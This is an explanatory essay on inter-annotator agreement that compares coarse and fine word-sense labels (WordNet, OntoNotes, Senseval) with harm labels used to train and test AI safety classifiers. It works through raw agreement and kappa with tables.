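# Coarse and Fine Labels for Harmful Model Outputs, and the Lesson from Word-Sense Annotation

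## The labelling tasks, the measures of agreement and the claim

Many computer systems that sort text learn from examples labelled by people, called annotators, who follow written instructions to pick a label for each item from a fixed list. Researchers call the extent to which annotators working independently pick the same label *inter-annotator agreement*. Researchers who study word meanings have been familiar with the problem of disagreement since the 1990s. They found that annotators agree far more often when the list offers a few broad meanings than when it offers many narrow ones, and they came to treat human agreement as the limit of what a machine could score. Developers of AI systems now collect labels that record whether a model's output is harmful. They face a similar choice between a few broad labels and many narrow ones, but the older findings may not apply to labels for harm.

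### Choosing a sense and judging an answer

Word-sense disambiguation is the task of deciding which listed meaning a word has in a given sentence. Most researchers have used the list in WordNet, a database of English that a group at Princeton University began in 1985. In *Number or Nuance*, Brown, Rood and Palmer (2010) give the example of the verb "control", which has eight senses in WordNet, shortened here: to have authority over; to lessen the intensity of; to operate something, such as a machine; to influence oneself or others skilfully; to check an experiment by running a parallel one; to verify against a duplicate register; to make certain of doing something; and to have a firm grasp of a subject.

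In the sentence "He controlled his temper in front of the class", one annotator might label "controlled" as "lessen the intensity of" and another as "influence oneself skilfully", and it would be hard to say that either had misread the sentence.

OntoNotes, a large collection of annotated text, uses a shorter list of senses made from WordNet's longer one. Hovy, Marcus and colleagues (2006) describe the procedure in *OntoNotes*. A linguist groups related WordNet senses, two people label a sample of 50 sentences with the groups, and if they agree on less than 90% of the sample, the linguist revises the groups. (The third version goes into use whatever its score, according to Brown and colleagues.) For the verb "drive", a single group about operating or travelling in a vehicle covers seven of WordNet's 22 senses. For "control", only two senses remain: to exercise power over something or hold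 it within limits, and to verify something by comparison with a standard. The man with the temper now clearly falls under the first. High agreement on OntoNotes senses is therefore partly a result of the procedure, since the linguists kept revising the groups until people agreed or the attempts ran out.

WordNet senses are *fine labels*, and OntoNotes senses are *coarse labels*. *Merging* means replacing several fine labels with one coarse label that covers them.

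For the newer task, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, give the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. One model declines but offers help in case the user is locked out of their own network. Another agrees and starts to list the steps. An annotator has to mark each answer as safe or harmful, which is easy here. It would be harder if an answer gave no steps but explained in general terms why older routers are easy to break into. An annotator who also had to name the type of harm would have to choose again, perhaps between crime and invasion of privacy.

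### What the harm labels are for

Developers use such labels to build *safety classifiers*, also called guard models, which assess whether a prompt or a model's output is harmful so that a system can block it or flag it for review. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional way to make one. People sort thousands of examples into safe and unsafe under a written policy, and the classifier trains on the result. The classifier isn't given the policy, so it has to infer the rule from what the unsafe examples have in common and how they differ from the safe ones. If annotators applied the policy inconsistently, the rule it has to infer is inconsistent too.

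Developers also use human labels to test the classifier. They take items that it did not train on and count how often its verdict matches the *reference label*, the label that they treat as correct. The reference label is usually the annotators' majority vote or an expert's ruling. Settling a disagreement by an expert's ruling is called *adjudication*. In one of OpenAI's internal tests, a model earned credit for an item only if its verdicts matched the reference labels under several policies at once. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) notes that teams producing training data and teams measuring safety both depend on these labels. A classifier learns mistakes from wrong labels in its training data, and its correct verdicts are counted as errors when the test labels are wrong. If the same annotators labelled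 both sets, a classifier that has learned their habits will score well even if those habits are bad.

Newer methods rely less on human labels but still use them. The gpt-oss-safeguard models read a developer's policy when they are used, so the developer does not need to train a new classifier for each policy. But OpenAI trained the internal forerunner of these models by rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts, and reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still do better. Models also now do much of the labelling. Mishra and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label nearly 42,000 pairs of prompts and answers, and had two people check a sample. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) uses synthetic training data. Its developers take each label from a list of harms and then generate text to fit it.

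### Three ways to make a harm label finer

A finer list of word senses just has more senses. Harm labels can be made finer by adding types of harm, adding steps of severity, or labelling different aspects of an exchange separately, and there is no reason to expect all of these changes to affect agreement in the same way.

A *harm category* is a named type of harm in a labelling scheme, such as harassment or self-harm. The number of categories varies between schemes. The industry consortium MLCommons lists 12 hazards in its AILuminate standard, which *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (2026) merges into seven categories. It merges some hazards because public data held too few examples to train on, and others, such as violence and weapons, because a classifier would detect them by similar features. Neither reason concerns annotators.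 Narrow categories also have practical uses. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, separate scores for each subcategory show developers where a classifier fails, and a company can match narrow labels to its own rules.

Harm categories also overlap more than dictionary senses are meant to. Hate speech and harassment both include threats against individuals, as Berlin and Swanda point out, so a single message can deserve both labels. If two annotators each pick only one, their labels may differ even though they agree about everything in the message.

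A *severity scale* grades how harmful an item is. The content filter in Microsoft's Foundry service covers four categories of harm (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and grades each as safe, low, medium or high. A customer then sets a threshold. At the medium setting, the filter flags both medium and high, which reduces the four grades back to two. Because the grades are ordered, a disagreement between low and medium is smaller than one between safe and high, which a plain list of categories can't show.

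A four-step scale can also measure the annotator's certainty instead of severity. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled prompts as completely safe, uncertain safe, uncertain harmful or completely harmful, and the researchers reduced these to safe and harmful for training and evaluation. Certainty and severity are separate, since an annotator can be sure that a prompt is mildly harmful, or unsure about one that might be very harmful.

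The remaining way is to label different aspects of an exchange separately. Berlin and Swanda give every conversation one label for intent (did someone try to cause or obtain harm?) and another for content (did harmful material appear?). A user who asks a chatbot to draft a defamatory message about a coworker shows harassing intent whether or not the chatbot complies. A user who asks for a summary of a public forum thread shows none, yet the summary may repeat abuse aimed at a real person. The two labels give four combinations:

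| Intent | Content | What it usually indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Someone probed the system and the model refused |
| No | Yes | Harmful material turned up after an innocent request |
| Yes | Yes | The safeguards failed, if the system produced the material |
| No | No | A clean conversation, which may still discuss the topic |

Other developers divide the exchange differently. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a grading model classifies intent as benign, dual-use or malicious from the prompt alone, and judges safety from the response. The training data for *GLiGuard* (2026) has separate labels for prompt safety, response safety and whether the model refused. GPT-4.1 then assigned each unsafe item one of 14 harm categories, so the dataset's labels are fine-grained in two ways, distinguishing both parts of the exchange and types of harm.

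Labels for these aspects can differ widely. In the data of Mishra and colleagues, about half the prompts are labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the answers are harmful, and the label on the prompt matches the label on the answer in just 50.46% of pairs. Part of that gap arises because two of the four sources of prompts used the malicious label for "prompt injections", attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not ask for anything harmful. Still, most of the mismatches are malicious prompts that received safe answers. Merging labels for different aspects also requires a decision that merging categories does not. Harassment and hate speech both clearly fall under "harmful", but someone has to decide whether a refused request for harassment also counts as harmful. Berlin and Swanda use one possible rule, under which the combined label is positive if either the intent label or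 the content label is positive.

### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is *raw agreement*, the share of items on which two annotators chose the same label. The two people who checked the sample for Mishra and colleagues each labelled 1,050 answers and gave the same label to 972 of them, a raw agreement of 92.57%. The first marked 161 answers as harmful and the second 103. Those totals are enough to work out the full table:

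| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 93 | 68 | 161 |
| First annotator: safe | 10 | 879 | 889 |
| Total | 103 | 947 | 1,050 |

Most of the agreement is on answers that both annotators marked safe. Of the 171 answers that at least one annotator marked harmful, both marked only 93 (54%) harmful. Because harmful answers are uncommon, an annotator who marked every answer safe without reading it would have agreed with the first annotator 85% of the time.

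*Kappa* corrects for this. If p is the raw agreement and c is the agreement to expect by chance, then

kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c)

The numerator is the amount by which the annotators' agreement exceeds chance, and the denominator is the largest amount by which it could. To find c, we suppose that each annotator keeps their own rate of marking answers as harmful but chooses which answers to mark at random. The first annotator's rate is 161/1,050, or 0.153, and the second's is 103/1,050, or 0.098. They would both mark an answer as harmful with probability 0.153 × 0.098 = 0.015, and both mark it as safe with probability 0.847 × 0.902 = 0.764. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.779. Kappa is then (0.926 − 0.779) / (1 − 0.779), which comes to 0.664 with unrounded figures.

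A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at chance level, and a negative value means that the annotators agreed less often than chance would predict. The version above is Cohen's kappa, which is for two annotators. Fleiss's kappa covers more than two and estimates chance agreement slightly differently. When Mishra and colleagues counted Gemini as a third annotator, all three gave the same label to 948 answers, and Fleiss's kappa was 0.72.

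They call this "substantial" agreement, a term from a scale that the statisticians Landis and Koch proposed in 1977 based on their own opinion. The correction for chance is also open to dispute, because annotators do not label at random and because kappa can fall sharply when one label is rare. A variant that fixes chance agreement at one half gives 0.851 for the two people in the table above. The same labels thus yield 0.93, 0.85 or 0.66 depending on the measure, so a comparison between two datasets means little unless it uses the same measure for both and accounts for how common harmful items are in each.

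### The claim

In the usual account of word-sense disambiguation, people do much better on coarse distinctions than on fine ones, and human performance is an upper bound for machines because machines are scored against human labels.

Brown and colleagues provide direct evidence for the first statement, having found much higher agreement with OntoNotes senses than with WordNet senses on the same sentences. The second rests more on argument. If two careful people often choose different senses, it is unclear what a machine would have to do to be right more often than they are, and Brown and colleagues think systems are unlikely to be more accurate than the annotations they train on. Together, the two statements suggest merging labels so that people agree more, which leaves machines room to score higher. For harmful outputs, that would mean preferring a plain choice between safe and harmful to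 a long list of harms, and losing the distinctions between harms that the list records.

But either statement could be true without the other. Suppose annotators do find narrow harm categories difficult, and their errors are mostly random slips. A majority vote or an adjudicator will remove many of the slips, and a classifier trained on thousands of labels might match the resulting reference labels more often than any single annotator does. Coarse labels would then be easier for people, but human agreement would not set an upper limit on the classifier's performance.

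But coarse labels will do little for agreement if most disagreement is about whether an answer is harmful at all. Merging harm categories only settles disputes about which harm an answer contains. Annotators who disagree over that vague answer about old routers will still disagree when "safe" and "harmful" are the only labels left, and no classifier, however well trained, can match both of them.

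## Experiments on coarse and fine word senses

Merging can only remove disagreements between labels that end up in the same group. Some word-sense researchers have measured how many disagreements this removes by regrouping labels that annotators had already assigned. Others have asked people to label sentences with the broad senses directly, which takes more work but is closer to how broad labels would be used in practice.

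### Merging labels that people had already assigned

In the 1990s, two teams independently labelled some of the same text. One marked WordNet senses throughout part of the Brown corpus, a standard collection of American prose. The other labelled 191 common nouns and verbs in sentences from that corpus and from the *Wall Street Journal*. In *A Case Study on Inter-Annotator Agreement for Word Sense Disambiguation*, Ng, Lim and Foo (1999) compared 30,315 sentences in which both teams had labelled the same word. The teams had chosen the same sense in 17,196 of them, or 57%, and agreement was about equally low for nouns and verbs. The average kappa over the 191 words was 0.317.

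Ng and colleagues then wrote a program to find out how agreement would change with fewer senses. For each word, it works as follows:

1. Take the word's full list of senses and the labels that both teams assigned.
2. For every possible pair of senses, calculate what kappa would be if the two were a single sense.
3. Merge the pair that gives the highest kappa.
4. Repeat with the shortened list until kappa reaches 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement.

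The program worked especially well on the noun "change". The teams had labeled 111 sentences using seven senses of the word, and they agreed on only 38% of the sentences, slightly less than chance would predict (kappa was −0.09). The program merged five senses related to alteration, such as the act of changing something and the result. It also merged the two senses related to money, the balance a customer gets back and coins of small value. With only those two groups left, the teams' labels matched on every sentence.

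For 95 of the 191 words, the program reached its target with at least two senses left:

| | Senses per word | Raw agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 53 nouns, before merging | 7.6 | 63.4% | 0.463 |
| 53 nouns, after merging | 4.0 | 94.3% | 0.862 |
| 42 verbs, before merging | 12.8 | 59.5% | 0.441 |
| 42 verbs, after merging | 5.6 | 93.5% | 0.852 |

For the other 96 words, the program stopped only when it had merged every sense into one. Agreement is then perfect but meaningless, because only one label is left, and kappa is undefined, because raw agreement and chance agreement are both 1 and the formula divides zero by zero. These 96 words account for 16,374 sentences (the total minus those in the table), or 54% of the data, so the high figures describe less than half of it. Ng and colleagues believe that some of the 96 words have senses too close for anyone to tell apart reliably.

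The 94% also doesn't measure how often people would agree if they labelled sentences with the merged senses. As Brown and colleagues point out, nobody labelled sentences that way. The program merged senses to remove disagreements from these particular labels, and it kept going until few were left, so a high score was guaranteed. If careless annotators had often confused a river bank with a bank that lends money, the program would have merged those senses too.

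Testing the groups on sentences the program had not used would reveal merges that only fit chance patterns in the data, but it wouldn't show how people would use the new labels. Someone has to write a definition for each merged sense, and annotators have to decide whether borderline sentences fit it. They might agree less often than merging the old labels suggests, or more often if the new definition is clearer than the old ones.

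### Groups drawn from the dictionary

The circularity disappears if the people who group the senses ignore the annotators' labels. Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum (2007), in *Making fine-grained and coarse-grained sense distinctions, both manually and automatically*, did this for 29 verbs from Senseval-2, the second in a series of contests for word-sense programs. The verbs had about 16 WordNet senses each, and pairs of annotators with linguistic training had agreed on 71% of the sentences. For each verb, two people grouped the senses separately by meaning and grammar, without looking at the sentences, and a third settled their differences. That left about eight groups per verb. (Most of these people had also worked as annotators, so they may have remembered which senses caused trouble.)

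When the researchers counted two senses from the same group as a match, agreement rose to 82%. When they instead sorted the senses at random into the same number of groups, agreement rose only to 74%. Having fewer labels therefore explains about three of the 11 points gained, and the rest came from grouping similar senses.

The gain varied widely between verbs. Agreement rose from 69% to 89% for "call" and from 66% to 100% for "replace", but barely changed for "begin" and stayed at 50% for "drift". Across all the verbs, grouping the senses removed 11 of the 29 points of disagreement. Most disagreements were between senses the researchers had judged different enough to put in separate groups.

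To find out what went wrong, Palmer and colleagues looked closely at "develop", which has 21 senses in WordNet. They trace the annotators' errors to four sources:

- **One sense includes another.** WordNet has one sense for creating products or "mental or artistic creations" and another for creating something by a mental act, such as a theory. Someone who develops a better way to introduce a laboratory technique could be doing either.
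- **The dictionary has a gap.** WordNet had no sense for developing land. The annotators understood the sentences perfectly well but stretched different senses to cover them.
- **The sentence is vague.** In "he played superbly", from the data for another verb, the writer could be praising how someone played the instrument or how they played the melody, and probably meant both.
- **The answer depends on facts about the world.** One sense of "develop" covers things that originate, such as a religious movement, and another covers natural growth, such as a flower's. Choosing between them for a tumour takes more medical knowledge than most annotators have.

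Grouping the senses solved most of these problems, which more careful annotators would not have done. In a sample of 50 sentences with "develop", 33 labels matched the adjudicated answer exactly and another 12 fell in the right group, so grouping raised the score from 66% to 90%. When a sentence is vague, a broad label also loses nothing that the writer had made clear. For developing land, though, adding the missing sense would be better than grouping.

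The researchers' own word-sense program made errors on the same distinctions that people found difficult. In eight of its 29 errors on "develop", it confused the two senses about creating things. Over all the verbs, its accuracy was 62.5% on the fine senses and 71.7% when the researchers scored it by sense group. Training it on the groups from the start gave about the same accuracy, 71.5%.

In a later experiment, annotators labelled sentences with the groups themselves, and agreement rose from 82% to 86%. The researchers had also written more explicit criteria for telling the groups apart, so it's unclear how much of the rise came from the criteria and how much from choosing among groups. Palmer, Babko-Malaya and Dang (2004), in *Different Sense Granularities for Different Applications*, mention a separate study in which grouping cut disagreement from 28% to 12%.

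Whether the lost distinctions matter depends on what the labels are for. Palmer, Dang and Fellbaum asked native speakers of four languages to translate "develop" in example sentences. Portuguese uses one verb in all the sentences, with a reflexive form for things that develop by themselves, so even the grouped senses are finer than a translator into Portuguese needs. Chinese and Korean use almost as many different verbs as WordNet has senses of "develop".

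SemEval, the successor to Senseval, grouped WordNet senses using a second dictionary. *SemEval-2007 Task 07* (Navigli, Litkowski and Hargraves, 2007) describes a contest in which programs labelled the senses of 2,269 words in five texts. A lexicographer matched each WordNet sense of these words to a main entry in the *Oxford Dictionary of English*, and senses that matched the same entry became one group. For the rest of the vocabulary, the organisers used an automatic version of this method, from *Meaningful Clustering of Senses Helps Boost Word Sense Disambiguation Performance* (Navigli, 2006). In Navigli's example, WordNet has separate senses of the noun "race" for a contest of speed and for any other competition, but the Oxford dictionary covers both in one entry.

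Grouping the senses halved the average number per word, from 6.18 to 3.06. Two of the organisers then independently labelled 710 of the words with the coarse senses and agreed on 93.8% of them. Navigli and colleagues cite much lower agreement, 67% to 73%, for other projects that used WordNet's fine senses. No one had adjusted the groups to raise agreement.

However, about 30% of the words in the contest had only one coarse sense, so there was nothing to disagree about. If the sample of 710 had the same share, the two organisers agreed on about 91% of the words with more than one coarse sense. Many of those words were also easy to label, because one sense of a word is often much more common than the others. Always choosing the sense that WordNet lists first was correct for 78.9% of the words in the contest, and the best program from an outside team reached 82.5%.

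### Labelling the same sentences both ways

For a rough comparison, annotators in another SemEval-2007 task used WordNet's fine senses and, according to Brown and colleagues, agreed on 86% of nouns and 72% of verbs. Three of the five texts appeared in both tasks. But the coarse labels also covered adjectives and adverbs, and the Oxford dictionary sometimes divides a word's meanings differently from WordNet, so the breadth of the senses may not explain the whole gap. Brown and colleagues designed their experiments to remove such differences, comparing WordNet's senses with the coarse ones from OntoNotes.

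OntoNotes avoids the main flaw of the merging program because people label new sentences with the groups after each revision, so the agreement is between people who used the coarse labels. The 90% rule is a loose test. Two annotators who would agree on 85% of sentences in the long run have about a one-in-five chance of passing it by agreeing on at least 45 of the 50 trial sentences. But luck in the trial can't keep agreement high once annotators move on to the full text, and by 2009 the project had labelled roughly 2,000 verbs with agreement of at least 87%. Hovy and colleagues also report that annotators worked at least three times as fast with coarse senses.

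For their first experiment, Brown and colleagues chose 40 verbs and about 70 sentences for each. Half the sentences used the verb's most common OntoNotes sense, and the rest covered its other senses as far as the corpus allowed. Two OntoNotes annotators had already labelled every sentence, and the researchers used the labels the annotators gave before adjudication. New pairs of annotators then labelled the same sentences with WordNet senses, in nearly the same software. The OntoNotes annotators had agreed on 91% of the sentences, while the WordNet annotators agreed on 56%.

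Coarse senses are broader than fine ones, and there are fewer of them. Annotators might disagree over WordNet senses simply because they lose track of a long list. If so, a project could keep its fine distinctions and show annotators a few at a time. Brown and colleagues first examined this with a regression, a statistical method that estimates the effect of one factor while holding another fixed. They estimated that coarse senses would raise agreement by 16.2 percentage points between lists of the same length. List length had no significant effect once they accounted for how broad the senses were.

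The second experiment directly tested the effect of list length. For each verb, the researchers took the 35 sentences with the most common OntoNotes sense. One pair of annotators chose from all the verb's WordNet senses, 14.6 on average. Another pair saw only the WordNet senses that OntoNotes had merged into that one coarse sense, 5.6 on average. The correct answer was always on the short list, and this pair did not have to rule out senses that were obviously wrong. To make sure the pair with the full list had to consider all of it, the researchers mixed in the verb's other sentences and left them out of the count.

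The short list did not improve agreement, which was 59% with the full list and 53% with the short one. The difference was not statistically significant. With 40 verbs, the experiment could have missed a small benefit, but a large one is unlikely, because the reported statistics imply a 95% confidence interval from about 15 points worse to about three points better with the short list. Chance agreement is also higher with fewer options, so correcting for it would probably make the short list look even worse.

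The third experiment compared the short WordNet lists with the OntoNotes lists, which were about equally long.

| Labels | Sentences per verb | Average number of senses | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | About 70 | 6.2 | 91% |
| WordNet, full list | About 70 | 14.6 | 56% |
| WordNet, full list | 35 | 14.6 | 59% |
| WordNet, short list | 35 | 5.6 | 53% |

Agreement still differed by 38 points when the lists were nearly equal in length. In a regression that adjusted for the remaining differences in length, the effect of coarse senses was 19.3 points.

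Both regression estimates are probably half the size they should be. In the third experiment, the lists were so similar in length that adjusting for length should have changed little, yet the adjustment appears to remove half of the 38-point gap. A likely explanation is that the software coded fine senses as −1 and coarse senses as +1, so each estimate measures the effect of a one-unit change, although fine and coarse are two units apart. Doubling the estimates gives 32.4 and 38.6 points, close to the raw gaps of 35 and 38. If so, the breadth of the senses accounts for nearly all of the difference in agreement, and the published figures understate Brown and colleagues' case.

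The two sets of senses differ in more than breadth, though. Before the experiments, linguists had tested the OntoNotes senses on annotators, rewritten those that caused disagreement, and added grammatical clues for telling them apart. They had not done this for WordNet's senses. The annotators were also different people, and those on the OntoNotes project may have had more practice. The experiments therefore show that annotators agree much more on broad senses that have been tested and revised than on narrow senses that haven't. They don't show how much annotators would agree on narrow senses after similar work.

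Brown and colleagues go further and take consistently low agreement as a sign that fine senses are the wrong labels for the task.

### Fine senses in the hands of lexicographers

The organisers of the first Senseval contest, in 1998, had put that kind of work into fine senses. In *Gold Standard Datasets for Evaluating Word Sense Disambiguation Programs*, Kilgarriff (1998) argues that annotators disagree for three reasons: the sentence is ambiguous, the definitions are poor, or someone has made a mistake. He proposes a remedy for each that leaves the senses as fine as they were. Annotators should be allowed to give more than one label, definitions should be clearer and have more examples, and annotators should be motivated experts.

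Kilgarriff cited a precedent from a related task, marking words as nouns, verbs and so on. One researcher had put the upper limit for agreement on this task at 97%. Two linguists who knew a detailed labelling scheme well then labelled 55,000 words separately and agreed on 99.3% of them. When they reviewed the rest together, they found that nearly all the differences were clerical mistakes, and they still disagreed about only 21 words.

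Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000), in *English Senseval*, describe how the contest applied these ideas. The senses came from Hector, a dictionary whose writers had drafted each entry while sorting real examples of the word. Its entries were longer than WordNet's and had many more examples. Two or three professional lexicographers labelled each of about 8,400 sentences, which covered 35 words. They could choose several senses or mark a sentence as unassignable, and another lexicographer decided when their labels differed. Palmer and colleagues add that the lexicographers could discuss confusing entries and have them revised before the final labelling. OntoNotes also revised its definitions, but by making the senses broader.

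The organisers then repeated the whole process for four words, as Kilgarriff (1999), in *95% Replicability for Manual Word Sense Tagging*, explains. Two lexicographers who had not seen the sentences labelled all 1,057 of them, and a third settled their differences. Kilgarriff compared the final labels with those from the first round and found that they agreed 95.5% of the time. He calls this figure *replicability*. The four words ranged from the one that had caused the most disagreement in the first round to the one that had caused the least:

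| Word | Senses | Sentences | Agreement between the two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| generous | 6 | 227 | 88.7% |
| onion | 5 | 214 | 98.9% |
| sack | 12 | 260 | 99.4% |
| shake | 36 | 356 | 95.1% |

"Shake" had six times as many senses as "generous" but still scored higher, because the definitions of "generous" overlapped. One covered anything abundant and another covered spacious rooms and buildings, and the word was labeled differently in the two rounds for a sentence about giving plants "generous root space".

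Replicability compares the final labels of two teams, after each has settled its own disagreements, whereas the pairwise agreement in the other experiments compares two individuals. Suppose that every lexicographer picks the right sense 90% of the time, and that their errors are random and never match. Two of them will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of sentences. A third then rules on the remaining 19% and gets 90% of those right, so the team's final labels are right 81% + 17.1% = 98.1% of the time. Two such teams will agree on about 96% of sentences, even though two individual lexicographers agree on only 81%.

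The real figures are similar. Palmer and colleagues report that agreement within each Senseval team was between 80 and 90 percent before the team resolved its disagreements. But the calculation works only if most disagreements are slips. If lexicographers were evenly split between two readings of a sentence, each team's final label would be a coin toss, and two teams would agree only half the time. High replicability is therefore evidence that most disagreements in Senseval were not lasting differences of opinion.

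The 95.5% also depends on a generous scoring rule. A lexicographer could give a sentence several labels, and Kilgarriff awarded partial credit when the two rounds overlapped without matching exactly. The rounds gave identical labels to 810 sentences (77%), partly overlapping labels to 240, and no label in common to seven. Counting any overlap as agreement would give 99%. Partial credit makes sense when two meanings both apply, but Brown and colleagues' 56% comes from a stricter task, in which annotators chose a single sense and no one resolved their disagreements.

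Two other measurements of pairwise agreement provide better evidence. Palmer and colleagues had their own annotators relabel sentences for 35 words from the first Senseval, using Hector's senses, and they agreed on 80%. *English Lexical Sample Task Description* (Kilgarriff, 2001) reports 85.5% agreement on WordNet's fine senses for the nouns and adjectives in Senseval-2. The annotators there were mostly students who had passed an aptitude test. A lexicographer had checked every entry beforehand and merged senses that were not distinct enough, and Kilgarriff shared his answers to annotators' questions with the whole group. He again gave partial credit for overlapping labels. Even so, annotators can agree on fine senses much more often than the 57% that Ng and colleagues found.

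Some of that improvement may be due to the words rather than the preparation. Verbs tend to have more senses than nouns and adjectives, and the verbs in Senseval-2 had twice as many senses as those in the first contest. Palmer and colleagues think this is the main reason agreement on the Senseval-2 verbs was only 71%. That seems to conflict with Brown and colleagues' finding that the length of the list of senses makes no difference. But both could be right if words with many senses also tend to have senses close in meaning. Shortening the list would then leave the hard choices in place.

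## What merging labels does to agreement scores

Most of the word-sense experiments measured the benefit of merging by raw agreement, which merging can never lower. Two annotators who gave an item the same fine label also give it the same coarse label, and some who gave it different fine labels now agree. Even the random groups that Palmer and colleagues tried raised agreement by three points. A rise in raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that the coarse labels are better. Kappa can rise or fall, because it corrects for chance agreement, which also increases when there are fewer labels.

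### Two sets of labels with the same scores

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 outputs, and each marks 40 as safe, 30 as harm A and 30 as harm B. The table shows two ways their labels might match up. In the left column, they always agree on which outputs are safe but often mix up the two harms. In the right column, they often disagree about whether an output is harmful, but when both call it harmful, they always agree on which harm it is.

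| | Harms confused | Safety disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose safe | 40 | 26 |
| Both chose harm A | 16 | 23 |
| Both chose harm B | 16 | 23 |
| One chose harm A, the other harm B | 28 | 0 |
| One chose safe, the other a harm | 0 | 28 |
| Raw agreement | 72% | 72% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Raw agreement after merging A and B | 100% | 72% |
| Kappa after merging A and B | 1 | 0.42 |

Before merging, chance agreement is 0.4² + 0.3² + 0.3² = 0.34 in both columns, so kappa is (0.72 − 0.34) / (1 − 0.34) = 0.58. Merging the harms leaves each annotator with 40 safe outputs and 60 harmful ones, which raises chance agreement to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. If the annotators disagreed only about which harm an output contained, merging removes every disagreement and kappa rises to 1. If they disagreed only about whether an output was safe, agreement stays at 72% and kappa falls to (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 −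 0.52) = 0.42.

To determine which of these situations they are in, a developer needs to know which pairs of labels the annotators confused. Raw agreement and kappa on the fine labels don't show this.

The fall in kappa is this large only because more than half of the outputs in the example are harmful. Suppose instead that 96% of outputs are safe, four harms account for 1% each, and the annotators agree on 96% of outputs and disagree only about whether an output is safe. Merging the four harms then lowers kappa from 0.49 to 0.48. When harm is rare, merging labels that nobody confuses lowers kappa only slightly.

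### Which mergers raise kappa

One minus kappa equals the disagreement that the annotators showed divided by the disagreement to expect by chance. Merging two labels takes something away from both quantities, so kappa rises only if

(observed disagreement between the two labels) / (chance disagreement between them) > (all observed disagreement) / (all chance disagreement)

*Cohen's kappa can always be increased and decreased by combining categories* (Warrens, 2010) builds on this condition, which Schouten published in 1986. In the example with confused harms, the left side is 0.28 / 0.18 = 1.56 and the right side is 0.28 / 0.66 = 0.42, so merging raises kappa. In the disputed safety example, the left side is zero.

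The right side is a weighted average of the left sides for all the possible pairs of labels. Unless every pair has the same ratio, at least one must be above the average and at least one below it. Warrens concludes that with three or more labels, some merger will raise kappa and another will lower it. (His theorem overlooks an exception. If the annotators label at random, every pair has a ratio of 1, and kappa stays at zero whatever one merges.)

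His example comes from a 1960 paper by Jacob Cohen, who devised kappa. In 200 families, the father and the mother each chose one of three personality descriptions for their oldest child. I, II and III stand for the descriptions here:

| Labels | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| I, II and III separate | 70% | 0.492 |
| I and II merged | 82% | 0.308 |
| I and III merged | 80% | 0.524 |
| II and III merged | 78% | 0.560 |

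The two measures rank the mergers in opposite orders. Parents disagreed most often over I and II, so merging those two raises raw agreement the most. But I and II were also the most popular descriptions, and parents choosing at random would have disagreed over them far more often than the real parents did.

Merging can also lower kappa in cases that aren't contrived. In an example from *Cohen's Kappa*, a set of University of York teaching notes, 94 schoolchildren answered a question about coughing, once on a form and once in an interview. Merging "no" with "don't know" raised raw agreement from 73% to 78%, but kappa fell from 0.41 to 0.39. According to the notes, merging tends to lower kappa when people's wrong answers are unrelated to the right ones, and to raise it when the labels form a scale and people miss by one step. When a doctor and a health visitor rated the health of 366 patients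 as poor, fair, good or excellent, merging poor with fair and good with excellent raised kappa from 0.13 to 0.31.

The program of Ng and colleagues repeatedly merged whichever pair of senses gave the highest kappa. Warrens's result also explains why it could nearly always find a merger that improved the score. In another of Warrens's examples, a table of 3,500 British fathers and sons by occupational status, kappa is 0.182 with five levels of status. Merging the levels into two groups can raise it to 0.406 or lower it to −0.282, depending on the groups. Warrens warns against choosing labels by statistics alone, since the merged labels may be reliable but make little sense.

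### Unsafe if any category applies

So far each output has had exactly one label. In many schemes, annotators instead answer a separate yes-or-no question about each harm category, and an output counts as unsafe if any answer is yes. BeaverTails, a public dataset of labelled model answers, uses this rule. One mistaken yes can then change the final label from safe to unsafe.

In a hypothetical example with 14 categories, each annotator wrongly flags a safe output 1% of the time in each category, independently of the other categories and the other annotator. The two annotators agree on any one category with probability 0.99² + 0.01² = 0.98. But each annotator flags none of the 14 categories with probability 0.99¹⁴ = 0.869, and so marks about 13% of safe outputs as unsafe. The two annotators agree on whether the output is safe with probability 0.869² + 0.131² = 0.77.

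Merging labels cannot lower raw agreement. The drop from 98% to 77% is only apparent, because the 98% is for one category at a time. The annotators give identical answers to all 14 questions on only 0.98¹⁴, or about 76%, of safe outputs, and merging raises that slightly, to 77%. A dataset's average agreement per category is therefore a poor guide to how often its annotators agree on whether an output is safe.

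The drop in agreement depends on the mistakes being scattered across different outputs. A nervous annotator might flag several categories on the same output, and if all their mistakes fell on the same 1% of outputs, agreement would stay at 98%.

On harmful outputs, the rule can raise agreement. Suppose a threatening message is both harassment and hate speech, and each annotator notices each harm 70% of the time, again independently. Two annotators then agree on each category with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Each annotator misses both harms 9% of the time, so they agree on whether the message is safe or unsafe with probability 0.91² + 0.09² ≈ 0.84. Whether the rule raises or lowers agreement across a dataset depends on how many of the outputs are harmful and how often the harmful ones fit several categories.

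### Rare and dominant labels

On the safe outputs in that calculation, kappa is zero in every category despite the 98% agreement, because the annotators' mistakes coincide only by chance. More generally, when one label is much more common than the other, chance agreement is high, and a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa.

The York notes derive the size of the effect for a simple case. Let s be the share of outputs that are truly harmful, and let each annotator be right with probability q, whether or not the output is harmful. Then

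kappa = s(1 − s) / [s(1 − s) + q(1 − q) / (2q − 1)²]

For annotators who are right 95% of the time, raw agreement is always 90.5%, but kappa varies:

| Truly harmful outputs | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 |
| 10% | 90.5% | 0.61 |
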